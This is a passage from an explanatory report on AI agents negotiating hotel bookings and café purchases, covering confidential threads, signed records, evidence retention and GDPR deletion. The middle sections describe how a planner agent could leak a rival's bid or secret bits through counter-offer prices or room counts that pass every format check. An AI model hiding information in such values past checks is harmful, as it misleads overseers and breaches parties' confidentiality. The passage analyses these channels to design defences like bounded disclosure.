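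Each hotel must see only its own deal. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short would have reason to raise its price. The airline therefore negotiates in three separate threads, none of which mentions the others, and links them in a private record that it signs.

Hotel A can read the airline's request, the offers, the acceptance and its own final decision. It would have the same material if the two companies had exchanged signed messages and saved them. So would Hotel A's auditor, who could verify the price of Hotel A's rooms but not whether the airline had treated the three bids fairly. Only the airline can connect the deals, and better technology wouldn't change this, because any system that respected the hotels' confidentiality would have to give them the same limited view.

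Eberhardt and Habiba limit the finding to competitors. The example doesn't cover an airline, a hotel and a compliance service that cooperate on one deal and might agree to share a single thread.

A shared record might still help inside the airline. A finance officer who joins a week later could retrieve all three threads and the linking record, and see why the airline booked 120 rooms at Hotel A at one price and 80 at Hotel C at another, even if the agent that planned the bookings no longer existed. But an airline with three ordinary signed logs could also save the linking record, so a shared record would be better only if it helped her find the evidence faster or more reliably.

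They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. It would compare their system with signed point-to-point messages, keeping the agents, gateways, ledgers, disclosure rules and saved evidence the same. The researchers would interrupt the work at awkward moments, such as after a hotel confirms but before the airline finds out. They would then measure what share of the necessary records an authorised person could retrieve and verify, and how long a restarted service took to establish the true outcome. They would decide beforehand how large a benefit would be meaningful and how much overhead would be acceptable. The most important part of the design is keeping the linking record in both versions, because otherwise the shared record would perform better only because it contained more evidence.

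### How a counter-offer can reveal a rival's bid

Separate threads don't keep the bids private if the airline uses one hotel's bid to bargain with another. Suppose Hotel B offers rooms at AED 580, and the airline's policy is to offer Hotel A AED 20 less than the best rival bid. Hotel A receives a counter-offer of AED 560. If it knows or guesses the policy, it can work out Hotel B's bid.

Eberhardt and Habiba's design tries to control what information leaves the airline by dividing the work between two agents. A private planner sees all the bids, while an "emissary" talks to the hotels. Ordinary code between them builds each message from an approved work order, which specifies the values to release.

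Tests of this code combined each of 18 work orders with 48 versions of the airline's private information. In all 864 checks, the code produced the message the work order called for, whatever the private information was. It also rejected 3,456 altered messages. The code itself therefore doesn't leak private information. But the planner chooses the values in the work order, and it may have used private information to choose them.

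Their simplest example is a request for $20 + s$ rooms, where $s$ is a secret that is either 0 or 1. Both 20 and 21 are reasonable numbers, so the request passes every check on format and range. A hotel that knows the scheme reads the secret, which is one bit of information, from the number. A price can carry more. If the airline may offer any whole number of dirhams from 500 to 627, it has 128 possible prices, and its choice can convey up to $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits.

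The 864 checks used fixed requests, so they don't cover a negotiation in which each offer depends on the previous one. They also don't test whether hidden instructions could manipulate the agents, or whether the planner could send information to the wrong recipient.

One known response is bounded disclosure, in which the airline accepts that a counter-offer will reveal something and limits how much. If it allows only four possible prices, each counter-offer can reveal at most two bits through the price. Three rounds could still reveal six bits, so the limit has to cover the whole negotiation.

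The airline could also replace bargaining with sealed bids. It would announce the rules, each hotel would bid without seeing the others' bids, and the rules would determine who won and what the airline paid. Without counter-offers, the airline couldn't use one bid to push down another. But it also couldn't haggle, and a losing hotel would still learn that its bid wasn't good enough. Eberhardt and Habiba's design includes neither approach. Having a person set the counter-offer doesn't solve the problem either, because a price based on Hotel B's bid reveals the same information whoever chooses it.

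### Keeping evidence and deleting data

If Hotel B complains that the airline used its bid this way, an arbitrator would have to compare Hotel A's thread with Hotel B's, so somebody must have kept both. The airline could show both threads to the arbitrator without giving either hotel the other's terms.

Eberhardt and Habiba expect each party to keep its own evidence, including the offer, the acceptance, the final decision, the proof of authority and whatever a reader needs to verify old signatures. They built their system on the AT Protocol, a network designed for social media, which doesn't guarantee that old records will be preserved. Records also can't be recalled once they have been distributed, because other people may have copied them. A business that relies on such a network could lose evidence it needs and be unable to withdraw records it regrets sharing.

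Confidential terms and personal data are a poor fit for a permanent log. Birkholz and colleagues allow a log to store only a record's hash, so that the business can keep the record elsewhere and delete it later. If the record is short, such as a price, anyone with the hash can try to recover it by hashing every likely price and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this. The order of entries may also reveal something about the business. Once every copy of the record is gone, the hash proves only that some record existed.

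The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase data about them, with an exception for data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. That exception makes it easier to justify keeping a signed agreement than an agent's entire chat history. Zhao suggests that an independent record contain only the fields needed to check the claim in question, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For the bean purchase, the bank needs the amount, the payee and the single-use code, but not the blend.

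A sensible division for the café's order would be as follows.

| Record | Who keeps a copy | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's grant | Café | The arbitrator, if anyone disputes the agent's authority |
| The agreement and both commitments | Café and Northside | Either company or the arbitrator |
| The payment approval and receipt | Café and its bank | The arbitrator |
| The agent's chat history | Café, for a short period | The arbitrator, if the dispute is about why the agent acted |

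The two companies should stop deleting relevant records as soon as a dispute begins. They could also agree in advance what happens if a record is missing. Under one fair rule, a company that promised to keep a record but can't produce it would have to prove its account some other way. Without such a rule, a company might benefit from losing a record that weakens its case.

The café owner's weakest point is probably the chat history, because her agent's supplier may hold the only full copy. Zhao advises buyers to ask the supplier which party writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain it. The café owner should ask before she signs up, while the supplier still wants her business.
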